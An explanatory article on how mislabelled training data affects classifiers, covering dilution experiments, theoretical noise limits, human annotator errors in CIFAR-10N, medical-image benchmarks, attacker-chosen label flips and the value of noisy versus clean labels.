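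This shortcut is of limited use because chance typically shifts each label's count by about three, which is more than the true label's average lead of one. If the random labels are drawn once and then kept, the true label is the single most common one for only about 13% of pictures at α = 100 and 18% at α = 10. The network still has to combine evidence from many different pictures to find the true class.

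Repeating images could also help by making memorisation harder. To test this, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 clean MNIST labels and added noisy labels either to the same 2,500 images or to new images from the rest of the dataset. Accuracy was essentially the same in both cases.

The control resolves the objection for MNIST at moderate noise levels. Only 57,500 other training images were available, so α could not exceed 23 without repeating images, far below the 100 in the main result. Digits are also easy to classify, and the researchers did not report a similar control for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where memorisation may do more harm.

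Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that wrong labels do less harm when they are redrawn during training than when they are fixed. Peng and Jin describe adding their errors "dynamically", which apparently means drawing a new label each time a picture came up. At a noise rate of 50%, each picture would then have its true label about half the time, and a network trained this way scored 85.4%. Networks trained from scratch with fixed wrong labels, described earlier, scored only about 58% at the lower rate of 40%. The network designs also differed, but design alone would not normally produce a gap as large as 27 points.

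### The theoretical limit

With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels can in theory be wrong without changing which classifier is best, if the errors are random and spread evenly across the other classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain neural networks can reach the best possible accuracy whenever the rate of this symmetric noise is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. At exactly that rate, every label is equally common for every picture, so the labels contain no information.

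The proof compares the probability p<sub>k</sub> that a picture belongs to class k with the probability q<sub>k</sub> that its noisy label is k. With symmetric noise,

q<sub>k</sub> = η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · p<sub>k</sub>.

Below the limit, the factor in front of p<sub>k</sub> is positive, so the most likely class is also the most likely label. Suppose a blurred picture has a 70% chance of showing a dog and a 30% chance of showing a wolf, and η is 80% with ten classes. The label is then "dog" with a probability of 16.7%, "wolf" with 12.2%, and each other class with 8.9%. A classifier that learned these probabilities exactly would answer "dog", as it would with clean labels. Dilution does not reach the limit at any finite α, because a share of the labels is guaranteed to be correct.

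The theorem assumes that the classifier is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true label probabilities as the number of training examples grows without limit. It gives no guarantee for a particular dataset of 50,000 pictures. Researchers have proved consistency only for some kinds of network. For networks with more parameters than training examples, the proof requires a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had earlier proved a related result for loss functions that symmetric noise does not bias, used with a family of classifiers of limited flexibility.

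Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out what happens with a finite amount of data. In their bound, the extra error caused by learning from n noisy examples is at most roughly

(1/κ) · √(V/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and κ measures how much of the difference between classes survives the noise. For a diluted set κ is 1/(1 + α), so the same guarantee at α = 100 needs about 10,000 times as many labels in total as it would with clean ones. The bound also assumes that the classifier makes as few errors as possible on its noisy training labels, which for a large network means memorising them. Such a network is so flexible that V is at least as large as n, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

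In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a small convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST stayed near its best until the noise rate approached 90%, then dropped suddenly. But a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy as noise increased. A linear classifier using features from a network that had not been trained on the noisy labels was hardly affected.

The guarantee also depends on the kind of labelling error. Zhu and colleagues proved that only symmetric noise leaves the best answer unchanged for every possible dataset. If every picture clearly belongs to one class, it is enough that the true label is the most likely label for each picture, even if the errors depend on the picture. But when pictures are ambiguous, uneven labelling errors can reverse which class appears more likely. Priebe and colleagues give a formula for two classes in which mislabelling 10% of one and 30%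 of the other can raise the classifier's error to twice its lowest possible value, even with unlimited data.

Training can also fail when the loss doesn't match the data. Cheng and Duchi (2025) showed in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that if the loss is slightly wrong for the problem, standard methods trained on raw noisy labels can miss the best classifier, even with unlimited data. Methods that first combine several noisy labels for each example into one can still find it.

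### Why noise is still costly

*Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 25.2% accuracy for cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise. Rolnick and colleagues reached 85% on the same dataset with 82% of the labels wrong. Replacing 80% of the labels leaves only 10,000 correct ones, far fewer than in Rolnick's diluted set.

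The shortage of correct labels probably explains only part of this 60-point gap. In an earlier comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply only when fewer than 10,000 clean pictures remained, so 10,000 correct labels should give much more than 25% accuracy. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from memorisation, since each picture in the replaced set has one fixed label. The 2016 ImageNet comparison also suggests that wrong labels on new pictures reduce accuracy even when the number of correct labels stays the same.

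Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that clean labels always do better than noisy ones for the same quantity of data. Their experiments also give no reason to collect random labels, since the extra copies in the main experiments added no new pictures or reliable information, and accuracy was highest without them. However, someone who already has a large noisy dataset and cannot tell which labels are right can still train a network to learn most of the task, if the errors are scattered and the dataset contains enough correct labels. The network will need more training, and measuring its accuracy will require a clean test set.

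## Does it matter which images are mislabelled?

Yes, training sets with the same share of wrong labels can give very different accuracies, depending on which images are mislabelled and what wrong labels they are given. On CIFAR-10, paid annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points more than the same number of similar mistakes assigned to random images. The difference is mainly in peak accuracy during training. Networks trained until they memorise their labels end at about the same accuracy with either kind of mistake.

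### Labels from paid annotators

To study real mistakes, Wei and colleagues had 747 Mechanical Turk workers relabel the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Three different workers labelled each picture, and workers had two minutes to label each batch of ten. The researchers rejected only answers that followed a mechanical pattern, such as the same class every time, so ordinary careless mistakes stayed in.

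CIFAR-10 already has reliable labels, so the researchers could count the mistakes in the new collection, CIFAR-10N, which contains several sets of labels for the same pictures. Single labels were wrong 17 to 18% of the time, and a majority vote among the three labels for each picture reduced the error rate to 9.0%. The "worst" set uses a wrong label for every picture that at least one worker mislabelled, which raises the rate to 40.2%.

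For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each picture, choosing one of 20 broad groups (such as fish or trees) and then one of the four to six classes in that group. Of these labels, 40.2% were wrong, and 25.6% were not even in the right group.

Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on each set for 100 passes and averaged five runs. For comparison, they calculated each set's transition matrix and used it to mislabel pictures at random. The same share of trucks were labelled "automobile" as in the human labels, but not necessarily the same trucks.

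| Training labels | Noise rate | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, same errors on random pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0% | 92.9% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, first label | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, second label | 18.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, third label | 17.6% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 5.8 |
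| CIFAR-10, worst label | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0% | 76.7% | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, single label | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 1.2 |

The last column isolates the effect of which pictures within each class are mislabelled. On CIFAR-10, this effect accounts for most of the harm. With majority-vote labels, human errors lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while the same errors on random pictures lowered it by only 0.8 points.

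Majority voting roughly halved the number of wrong labels but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 30%, from an average of 7.4 points to 5.2. When the errors were on random pictures, the same reduction in the noise rate cut the loss by 59%. Voting probably removes mostly careless slips, since two workers seldom make the same one, and leaves the mistakes on pictures that mislead several people.

There are at least two possible reasons why the difference was so small on CIFAR-100. First, the transition matrix may already capture much of the harm. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, one wrong label was more common than the right one, so a classifier that learned the usual label for the class would be wrong no matter which pictures were mislabelled. Second, the errors may depend less on the picture than they do in CIFAR-10. The researchers sorted each class into five groups of similar pictures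 and tested whether the pattern of errors differed between groups. It did for nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, but for only about half of the classes in CIFAR-100. However, each CIFAR-100 class has a tenth as many pictures, which makes differences harder to detect.

Some of the CIFAR-100 errors are also debatable. The dataset includes photographs of men holding flatfish, which are officially labelled "flatfish" but which many workers labelled "man".

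Human labelling errors depend on the workers as well as on how ambiguous the pictures are. If all the CIFAR-10 pictures had been equally hard and the workers' mistakes independent, about 44% of the pictures would have received at least one wrong label. The actual share was 40%, so mistakes fell repeatedly on the same pictures only a little more often than they would have by chance. In the "worst" set, the noise rate ranged from 30% to 59% across ten randomly chosen batches of pictures, and Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers gave low-quality answers in the worst batch.

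### Why mistakes on ambiguous pictures do more harm

A network can fit a plausible wrong label more easily than an absurd one. Suppose that, partway through training, a network gives a blurred truck a 45% probability of being an automobile. If the truck is mislabelled "automobile", the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.45, or 0.8. If a sharp photograph of a truck is mislabelled "frog", and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.5%, the loss is 5.3. The network needs only a small adjustment to fit the blurred truck's label, and it can use features that other blurred trucks share. To fit the "frog" label, it has to memorise details of that one photograph.

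This agrees with what Wei and colleagues observed during training. The network became more than 95% confident in a wrong class for more of the training pictures when the labels contained human errors than when the same errors were placed on random pictures.

Mistakes on ambiguous pictures are also harder to average out, because similar pictures tend to have the same wrong label. An invented example shows the effect. A very large set of dog and wolf pictures is spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1 by how wolf-like the animal looks. All the animals below 0.5 are dogs and all those above it are wolves. One classifier takes a majority vote among the labels of very similar pictures, and another copies the label of the closest picture. In each row of the table, 10% of the labels are wrong (slightly more in the last row).

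| Pictures with wrong labels | Boundary found by voting | Accuracy, voting | Accuracy, copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all pictures | 0.5 | 100% | 90% |
| A random third of those from 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.5 | 100% | 90% |
| All the wolves from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 90% | 90% |
| Just over half of the wolves from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 80% | 90% |

Scattered errors don't move the boundary, because correct labels outnumber them in every local area. Errors near the boundary don't move it either if they affect both classes equally and remain a local minority. The boundary moves when the errors mostly mislabel one class as the other and outnumber the correct labels nearby. More images would not help in that case, because annotators who label dog-like wolves as dogs would mislabel the new ones in the same way.

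Real pictures can be ambiguous even to an expert, so near the boundary the classes overlap. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give a formula that covers this case. In terms of the example, let p be the probability that a picture shows a wolf, and q the probability that its label is "wolf". If wolves like this one get the label "dog" with probability a, and dogs like it get the label "wolf" with probability b, then

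q = (1 − a − b) · p + b.

On the true boundary, p is ½ and q is ½ + (b − a)/2, so the boundary stays in place if the two error rates are equal there, even if both are 40%. But if annotators mislabel 40% of the wolves near the boundary and none of the dogs, q is 0.6p, and "wolf" is the more common label only when p is above 83%. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would answer "dog" for pictures that were 80% likely to show a wolf.

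Human mistakes are often lopsided in this way. The workers who labelled CIFAR-10N preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer". In CIFAR-100N, they used "man" more than 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times, although each class has 500 pictures.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, got a similar result with artificial errors on CIFAR-10. They measured how closely each picture resembled the typical picture of other classes, then mislabelled pictures either according to this resemblance or evenly within each class. With 40% of labels wrong and the wrong labels drawn from the two most similar classes, accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower when errors depended on resemblance than when they were spread evenly. This held for all four training methods they tested, each meant to resist label noise.

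The order reversed when 60% of the labels were wrong and all the errors went to the most similar class. Accuracy was then 6 to 29 points higher when the errors depended on the picture than when every picture in a class was equally likely to be mislabelled. If every picture has the same 60% chance of getting the same wrong label, wrong labels outnumber correct ones among all kinds of pictures in the class. If the chance varies, some kinds of pictures keep mostly correct labels, and the classifier can still learn from those.

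Which picture-dependent pattern the labelling errors follow seems to matter less for standard training. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) used four image classifiers to label CIFAR-10 pictures degraded with blur, frost, low contrast and similar effects, then trained a new network on the undamaged pictures with these labels. It compared this approach with an older benchmark in which weak classifiers had labelled undamaged pictures.

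| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% |
| Frost, mild | 10.1% | 85.0% |
| Weak classifiers | 19.4% | 79.1% |
| Snow, moderate | 19.4% | 78.9% |
| Weak classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% |
| Low contrast, severe | 47.3% | 59.1% |
| Random speckle, moderate | 49.2% | 60.6% |

Accuracy differed by at most about four points between sets with similar noise rates, even though the errors were very different. Speckle made the classifiers label many other pictures "frog", so only 24% of the pictures with that label showed one. However, at the highest noise rates, two noise-robust methods lost far more accuracy with labels from degraded pictures than with labels from weak classifiers. Islam and colleagues attribute this to plausible wrong labels having a low loss, which these methods treat as a sign that a label is correct.

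### Peak and final accuracy in medical images

In the dog and wolf example, a classifier that copies the closest label is 90% accurate wherever the errors are. A network resembles the voting classifier when its accuracy peaks and the copying classifier once it has memorised its labels, so the position of the errors should affect peak accuracy much more than final accuracy.

A benchmark of medical images is a good test because it reports both measures. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-50 on PathMNIST, a set of about 90,000 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They used symmetric noise and a more realistic kind in which the wrong label was plausible for the image. They drew each plausible label according to the probabilities that a network trained on clean images assigned to the wrong classes.

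| Noise rate | Peak, symmetric | Peak, plausible | Final, symmetric | Final, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.3% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 76.6% | 52.3% | 56.5% |
| 90% | 13.4% | 20.8% | 10.2% | 15.1% |

With half of the labels wrong, plausible errors lowered peak accuracy by 17 points more than symmetric errors did, but final accuracy was 4 points higher with plausible errors. With 20% of the labels wrong, the kind of error made little difference to peak or final accuracy.

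Peak accuracy probably falls sharply between 20% and 50% noise because the plausible wrong labels go to only a few classes. Oyen and colleagues show that if a class's errors are divided evenly among s other classes, the true label remains the most common one while the noise rate is below s/(s + 1). That limit is 89% when errors go to all eight other classes in PathMNIST, but only 50% when they all go to one. A noise rate of 90% exceeds the limit even for symmetric noise, so accuracy should be close to guessing (11%).

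The benchmark's plausible errors are only partly realistic. Ma and colleagues gave each image a different probability of error, but they drew it at random, so blurred or ambiguous images were no more likely to be mislabelled than clear ones. Their experiment therefore tests how accuracy depends on which wrong label an image gets, while the CIFAR-10N comparison tests how it depends on which images are mislabelled. Making either more realistic seems to lower peak accuracy.

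Peak accuracy also fell steeply on three other medical datasets, all with some classes much larger than others. As the noise rate rose from 20% to 50%, peak accuracy dropped by 11 points for skin lesions, 20 for blood cells and 22 for scans of abdominal organs.

Training without clean labels can sometimes come close to these peaks. On PathMNIST at a noise rate of 50%, the researchers also used noisy validation labels to choose when to stop training. Accuracy was 93.0% with symmetric noise and 76.3% with plausible errors, both within a point of the peak. But on a set of chest X-rays, stopping this way gave 34.3%, 9 points below the peak and slightly below the accuracy at the end of training.

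The X-rays are in the part of the benchmark that uses mistakes from actual medical work. Software had extracted their labels from radiologists' reports. Another dataset has 1,600 training photographs of retinas. Community health workers graded these for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale, while the test labels came from expert consensus. Standard training peaked at 61.5% and ended at 46.4% on the retinas, and peaked at 43.1% and ended at 37.1% on the X-rays.

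It is unclear how much the wrong labels contributed to the low accuracies, because both tasks are hard and the researchers did not train on clean labels for comparison. The 15-point drop on the retina images is consistent with the network memorising wrong labels, but a large network trained on only 1,600 images might lose some accuracy late in training even if every label were correct.

### Why web noise can be mild and human noise harsh

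Jiang and colleagues usually found web noise less harmful than symmetric noise, while Wei and colleagues found human errors more harmful than class-dependent ones. These results are mostly compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because the two teams used different kinds of mislabelled pictures and probably measured accuracy at different times.

Many of the mislabelled web pictures showed things outside the class list, whereas every picture in CIFAR-10N belonged to one of the ten classes. When workers labelled a blurred truck as an automobile, they taught the network a mistake that it could repeat on every blurred truck in the test set.

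Wei and colleagues do not state whether they report peak or final accuracy, but their figures are too high for a network that has memorised its labels. With 40% of labels wrong, the proportional formula for final accuracy would give about 56%, but they report 77.7% for human errors and 86.7% for random ones. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* reports much lower accuracies, which are probably final, and in those results human errors did slightly less harm than symmetric noise at about the same rate. As with the tissue images, human errors appear to do more harm than random ones near peak accuracy, but slightly less by the end of training.

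The web results partly follow the same pattern. At high noise rates on Mini-ImageNet, web noise reduced the fine-tuned network's final accuracy much less than symmetric noise did, but this was not true of peak accuracy. On Stanford Cars, web noise also reduced peak accuracy much less, so the timing of the measurement cannot explain the whole difference between the two kinds of noise. Stanford Cars may have too few images per class for scattered errors to cancel out.

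### When the errors gather in one class

Average accuracy can hide the harm from errors concentrated in a few classes. *Noisy Ostracods* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 71,466 images of ostracods, which are tiny crustaceans with shells. Specialists identified the specimens over ten years. When the researchers checked a fifth of the images, they found problems with only 5.6% of them, and more than half of these problems were bad images (with broken shells or poor exposure, for example) rather than wrong names.

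But in one class, which the specialists had used as a catch-all for several related genera, about three quarters of the images should have had a different label. Other classes existed only because of typing errors. Some species look almost identical in photographs, although the specialists had identified them from the shells themselves. For these species, even correct labels may be effectively arbitrary for a network trained only on the photographs.

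A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 96.0% accuracy on the corrected test images, but its recall, the share of a class's images that it recognised, averaged only 77.8% across classes. Wrong labels can explain only part of that gap, since the largest class had more than 20,000 times as many images as the smallest, and networks often do badly on rare classes even when every label is right. Still, someone who needs to recognise one of the badly labelled classes can't rely on a low overall noise rate.

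### Errors chosen by an attacker

The worst case for a given noise rate is an attacker who chooses which labels to change. The harm is limited if the classifier has unlimited data and learns the most common label for each kind of picture. Suppose a share p of very similar pictures are wolves and the rest are dogs, with p above ½. To make the classifier answer "dog", the attacker must change slightly more than p − ½ of the labels. Accuracy on these pictures then falls from p to 1 − p, a loss of 2p − 1, which is just under twice the share of labels changed. A noise rate of η can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 2η. The last row of the dog and wolf table reaches this limit, with 10% of labels wrong and a loss of 20 points. A real network with limited data could lose more.

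Experiments confirm that deliberately chosen errors do more harm than random ones. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial points in ten classes and compared several ways of placing the errors. Accuracy fell most when they labelled the clearest examples, those furthest from any class boundary, as the next most likely class. The drop was significant even at noise rates of 10% and 20%. A wrong label on an ambiguous example does less harm because the classifier would often have been wrong about similar examples anyway. The difference between chosen and random errors seemed to shrink in data with more dimensions and more classes.

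*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports a similar result for real pictures when a server combines training updates from several sources. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, deliberately chosen label changes consistently lowered a small network's accuracy more than random changes did, even when the server combined the updates in ways meant to limit the influence of bad data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of such attacks, also describes work on spam filters in which changing a small fraction of the labels made detection significantly worse.

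Human annotators' errors reduce accuracy much less than the theoretical worst case. With majority-vote labels on CIFAR-10, a noise rate of 9% could reduce accuracy by up to 18 points, but the actual loss was 5.2. With the "worst" labels, the limit was about 80 points and the actual loss was 15.2.

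## How many noisy labels is one clean label worth?

In classical theory, with two classes and random errors, one clean label is worth about 1.6 noisy labels when the noise rate is 10%, and 25 when it is 40%. Random errors do less harm when there are more classes, so with 1,000 classes and a 40% noise rate, one clean label is worth fewer than 3 noisy ones. Neural networks trained in the standard way usually benefit less from noisy labels than the theory allows, and for image classifiers this gap seems to grow with the size of the training set. None of these figures applies when annotators make the same mistake on every picture of a certain kind, because extra labels then repeat the mistake.

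### The classical answer for two classes

A classifier can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. It can be right about a picture whose label is wrong, or wrong about a picture whose label is right. If both are wrong they agree, since two classes leave only one wrong answer. Let R be the classifier's true error rate, and suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. The classifier then disagrees with a share of the labels equal to

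(1 − R) · η + R · (1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η) · R.

Noise adds the same η to every classifier's rate of disagreement with the labels and multiplies the differences between classifiers by 1 − 2η, without changing their order. At a noise rate of 30%, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with 32% and 34% of the labels, so the better one still has the lower rate, but by two points instead of five.

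A smaller gap takes more labels to detect. Chance variation in a rate measured on n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a gap 2.5 times smaller takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as many labels. In general, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2η)².

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published this analysis in 1988. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey from November 2026, gives a modern statement. Suppose a learning algorithm chooses from a list of |H| classifiers, one of which is perfect. It will end up with a true error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels and has at least

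m = 2 · ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε² · (1 − 2η)²)

labels to compare them on. With a million classifiers, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, m is about 14,000 for clean labels, 39,000 at a noise rate of 20% and 350,000 at 40%.

The theorem requires every label to have the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The algorithm needs an upper limit on η that is below 50%, which it can estimate from a separate noisy sample. It must also find the classifier with the fewest disagreements, which can take an impractical amount of computing even for some simple kinds of rule. The theorem extends to infinite families of classifiers, with a measure of the family's flexibility replacing ln|H| and the same factor for noise. Diochnos also notes that Laird found a tighter bound, in which m grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

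The same factor appears in the much simpler problem of deciding which of two classes is more common in a group of pictures. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) gives a formula by which about 150 clean labels are enough to get this right with 95% confidence when the split is 60 to 40, compared with about 940 labels at a noise rate of 30%. The paper describes its bounds as loose and says fewer labels are enough in practice.

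A better method could not avoid the penalty at high noise rates. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves a limit that holds for every method. Suppose two classifiers give different answers on a share Δ of all pictures, and one of them is the true rule. If the number of noisy labels n is so small that

n · Δ · (1 − 2η) · ln((1 − η)/η) ≤ ½,

then any way of choosing between them will be wrong at least a quarter of the time for one of the two possible truths. If the classifiers differ on 1% of pictures, 60 labels are too few at a noise rate of 20%, and 600 are too few at 40%. The requirement grows about tenfold between those noise rates, close to the ninefold growth in the classical factor.

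### Why more classes help

With K classes, a classifier and a label can both be wrong and still disagree. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives the corresponding formula for symmetric noise, in which the rate of disagreement is

η + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · R.

Symmetric noise weakens a network's first training steps by the same factor that multiplies R. This factor is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, so the classifiers keep their order. The argument about chance variation then gives the number of noisy labels needed to replace one clean label.

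| Noise rate η | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 25 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 50% | no number is enough | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 80% | – | 81 | 25 |

A wrong label does harm by supporting classifiers that make the same error. With two classes, every wrong label on a truck supports any classifier that gets that truck wrong. With 1,000 classes, a truck labelled "frog" supports only classifiers that also predict "frog" for that truck, not those that predict "automobile". If 40% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, each wrong class receives 40% of the labels on trucks with two classes, but only 0.04% with 1,000.

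This advantage depends on the errors being spread across the other classes. If all the mislabelled trucks are labelled "automobile", the two-class case applies again and the factor goes back to 1 − 2η, even if the dataset has a thousand classes.

The table is probably too pessimistic for large numbers of classes, because it comes from a guarantee that doesn't account for how thinly the wrong labels are spread. When wrong labels almost never match each other, an ideal learning method could treat them almost like missing labels.

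### The information in a noisy label

Information theory gives a different estimate, which does take the spread into account. Before anyone labels a picture, K equally common classes leave an uncertainty of log K. A clean label removes all of it. After a noisy label, two questions remain open: whether the label is wrong, and if so, which of the other K − 1 classes is right. The share of the uncertainty that the noisy label removes is

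λ = 1 − (H(η) + η · log(K − 1)) / log K,

where H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether the label is wrong. With ten classes and 20% noise, the uncertainty falls from 3.32 bits to 1.36, so λ is 0.59 and one clean label is worth about 1.7 noisy ones.

In Xu and colleagues' model, each noisy label counts as λ clean labels, so n<sub>g</sub> clean labels and n<sub>w</sub> noisy ones have an effective sample size of n<sub>g</sub> + λn<sub>w</sub>, provided that the errors are independent. For two classes, λ is smaller than the classical factor. One clean label is worth 1.9 noisy ones at a noise rate (η) of 10% and 34 at 40%. Near 50%, the two factors are roughly proportional, with λ approaching 0.72 · (1 − 2η)². For 1,000 classes, λ is larger than the classical factor, and one clean label is worth 2.0 noisy ones at a noise rate of 40%.

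For neural networks, λ is best treated as a rule of thumb, since it assumes that training extracts everything a label could reveal and that every bit is equally useful. In an early test, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits from MNIST and gave each label an 80% chance of being wrong. They corrupted the labels once, before training, so the network could not average the errors away by seeing a picture repeatedly. It still misclassified only 8.2% of the test digits, compared with 1.0% after clean training. The formula predicted that 60,000 such labels would be worth 1,148 clean ones, and about 1,000 clean labels gave a similar result.

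The 2016 ImageNet experiment fits less well. Dividing the clean-equivalent sizes calculated earlier by the 1.2 million training images gives the measured value of each noisy label.

| Noise rate η | Share of correct labels | Value by λ | Value by the classical factor | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
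| 32% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The information formula predicts that each wrong label does as much harm as removing 1.3 to 1.6 images, but the measured harm was equivalent to removing 2.0 to 2.6. The classical factor comes closer but still underestimates the harm at every noise rate. Errors already in ImageNet don't explain the gap. If 8% of the original labels were wrong, the predicted value at the highest noise rate would be 0.60 instead of 0.59, which would widen the gap slightly.

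The shortfall was much larger on CIFAR-100. At noise rates of 20, 30 and 40%, λ is 0.69, 0.57 and 0.45, but the clean-equivalent sizes from the pruning experiments give values of about 0.31, 0.19 and 0.15.

Memorisation is probably the main reason. An ideal learner that had seen thousands of trucks would conclude that a truck labelled "frog" was mislabelled, and ignore the label. Standard training instead adjusts the network more strongly towards "frog" as the network becomes surer that the picture shows a truck. The three comparisons fit this explanation. The small MNIST network, whose settings the researchers tuned on held-out data, came close to the prediction, while the CIFAR-100 networks, which had 200 passes in which to memorise their labels, fell furthest short. But the datasets and networks also differed in many other ways.

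Training for too short a time can also limit how much a model learns from noisy labels. In Peng and Jin's ImageNet experiment with half the labels wrong, doubling the training time improved accuracy.

A recent result for text classification also falls below the theory. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a pretrained network that reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. A language model wrote and labelled the 2,818 training examples. With 20% symmetric noise, the full set was worth about 1,098 clean examples, or 0.39 each. Most of the questions had between 3 and 12 options, for which λ runs from 0.42 to 0.61. The result comes from a single training run and a fitted curve, so the researchers trust only its order of magnitude.

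### Does noise shift the learning curve or flatten it?

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. For many tasks, over a wide range of sizes, the error on new examples is roughly c · N<sup>−β</sup>, where N is the number of training examples and c and β are constants. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −β. If the exchange rate is fixed, so that every noisy label is worth λ clean ones, the error becomes c · (λN)<sup>−β</sup>, a line with the same slope, shifted upwards. The same multiple of extra data then makes up for the noise at any dataset size. If noise also makes the line shallower, each noisy label is worth less in a large dataset than in a small one.

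Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, found that label noise changed the slope of the learning curve. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on sets of 90 to 90,000 pictures of crops and weeds, in nine classes, taken by a robotic camera and labelled automatically with almost no errors. They then repeated the experiment with 5% symmetric noise. With clean labels, β was about 0.62 for the top-1 error rate and 0.58 for the cross-entropy loss. The noise lowered these exponents by 0.242 and 0.31, respectively.

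That is a large effect for so little noise. Halving the error rate would take about 3 times as many clean images, but 6 times as many noisy ones. If the two fitted lines met at 900 images, where the straight part of the curve begins, 9,000 noisy images would be worth only about 3,700 clean ones, or 0.41 each, whereas λ would be 0.86.

Part of the change in the loss is unavoidable and has little to do with slower learning. A network that perfectly matched the noisy labels would give the true class a probability of 95%, so its loss on a clean test picture could never fall below −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, however much data it had. A straight line fitted to a curve approaching such a floor looks shallower, even if the loss above the floor falls just as fast as before. In a simple mathematical model of learning, *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) finds that noisy labels give the same exponent as clean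 ones once the floor is subtracted.

The top-1 result is harder to explain away, because symmetric noise at 5% does not change which answer is best. But it was measured at only one noise rate, on 900 test images. The researchers also used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training.

Noisy labels were also worth less in larger datasets in the CIFAR-100 experiments. At a noise rate of 20%, each label was worth just under half a clean one in a set of 10,000 images, 0.38 in a set of 25,000 and 0.31 in the full set of 50,000. (These values are again interpolated between the reported accuracies.) Memorisation would produce this pattern, because it reduces a network's accuracy by roughly the same proportion at every size, while a network with clean labels keeps improving, so the noisy set falls further behind. When Khan and Misri doubled their text dataset, the value rose from 0.34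 to 0.39, but a difference that small between single runs means little.

Theory also gives a reason to expect a change in slope. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) analyses a kernel method that predicts numbers instead of classes. When the training values contain random errors, the avoidable part of the test error at first falls with the same exponent b as for clean data. Beyond a certain number of examples, the exponent drops to b/(1 + b) if the regularisation is tuned as well as possible. With too little regularisation, the error stops falling. The researchers explain that a small dataset lets the method absorb noise in directions that hardly matter to its predictions. To improve further, the method has to get those directions right as well, and the absorbed noise then does harm.

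With less noise, the slope changes at a larger dataset size, so experiments on small datasets can miss the change. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) reports a similar change for a kernel classifier on MNIST. The formula would turn the plant study's exponent of 0.62 into 0.38, almost exactly the value measured for top-1 error. This may be a coincidence, since the theory was developed for a different kind of task and the formula predicts an exponent of 0.37 for the loss, where the measured value was 0.27.

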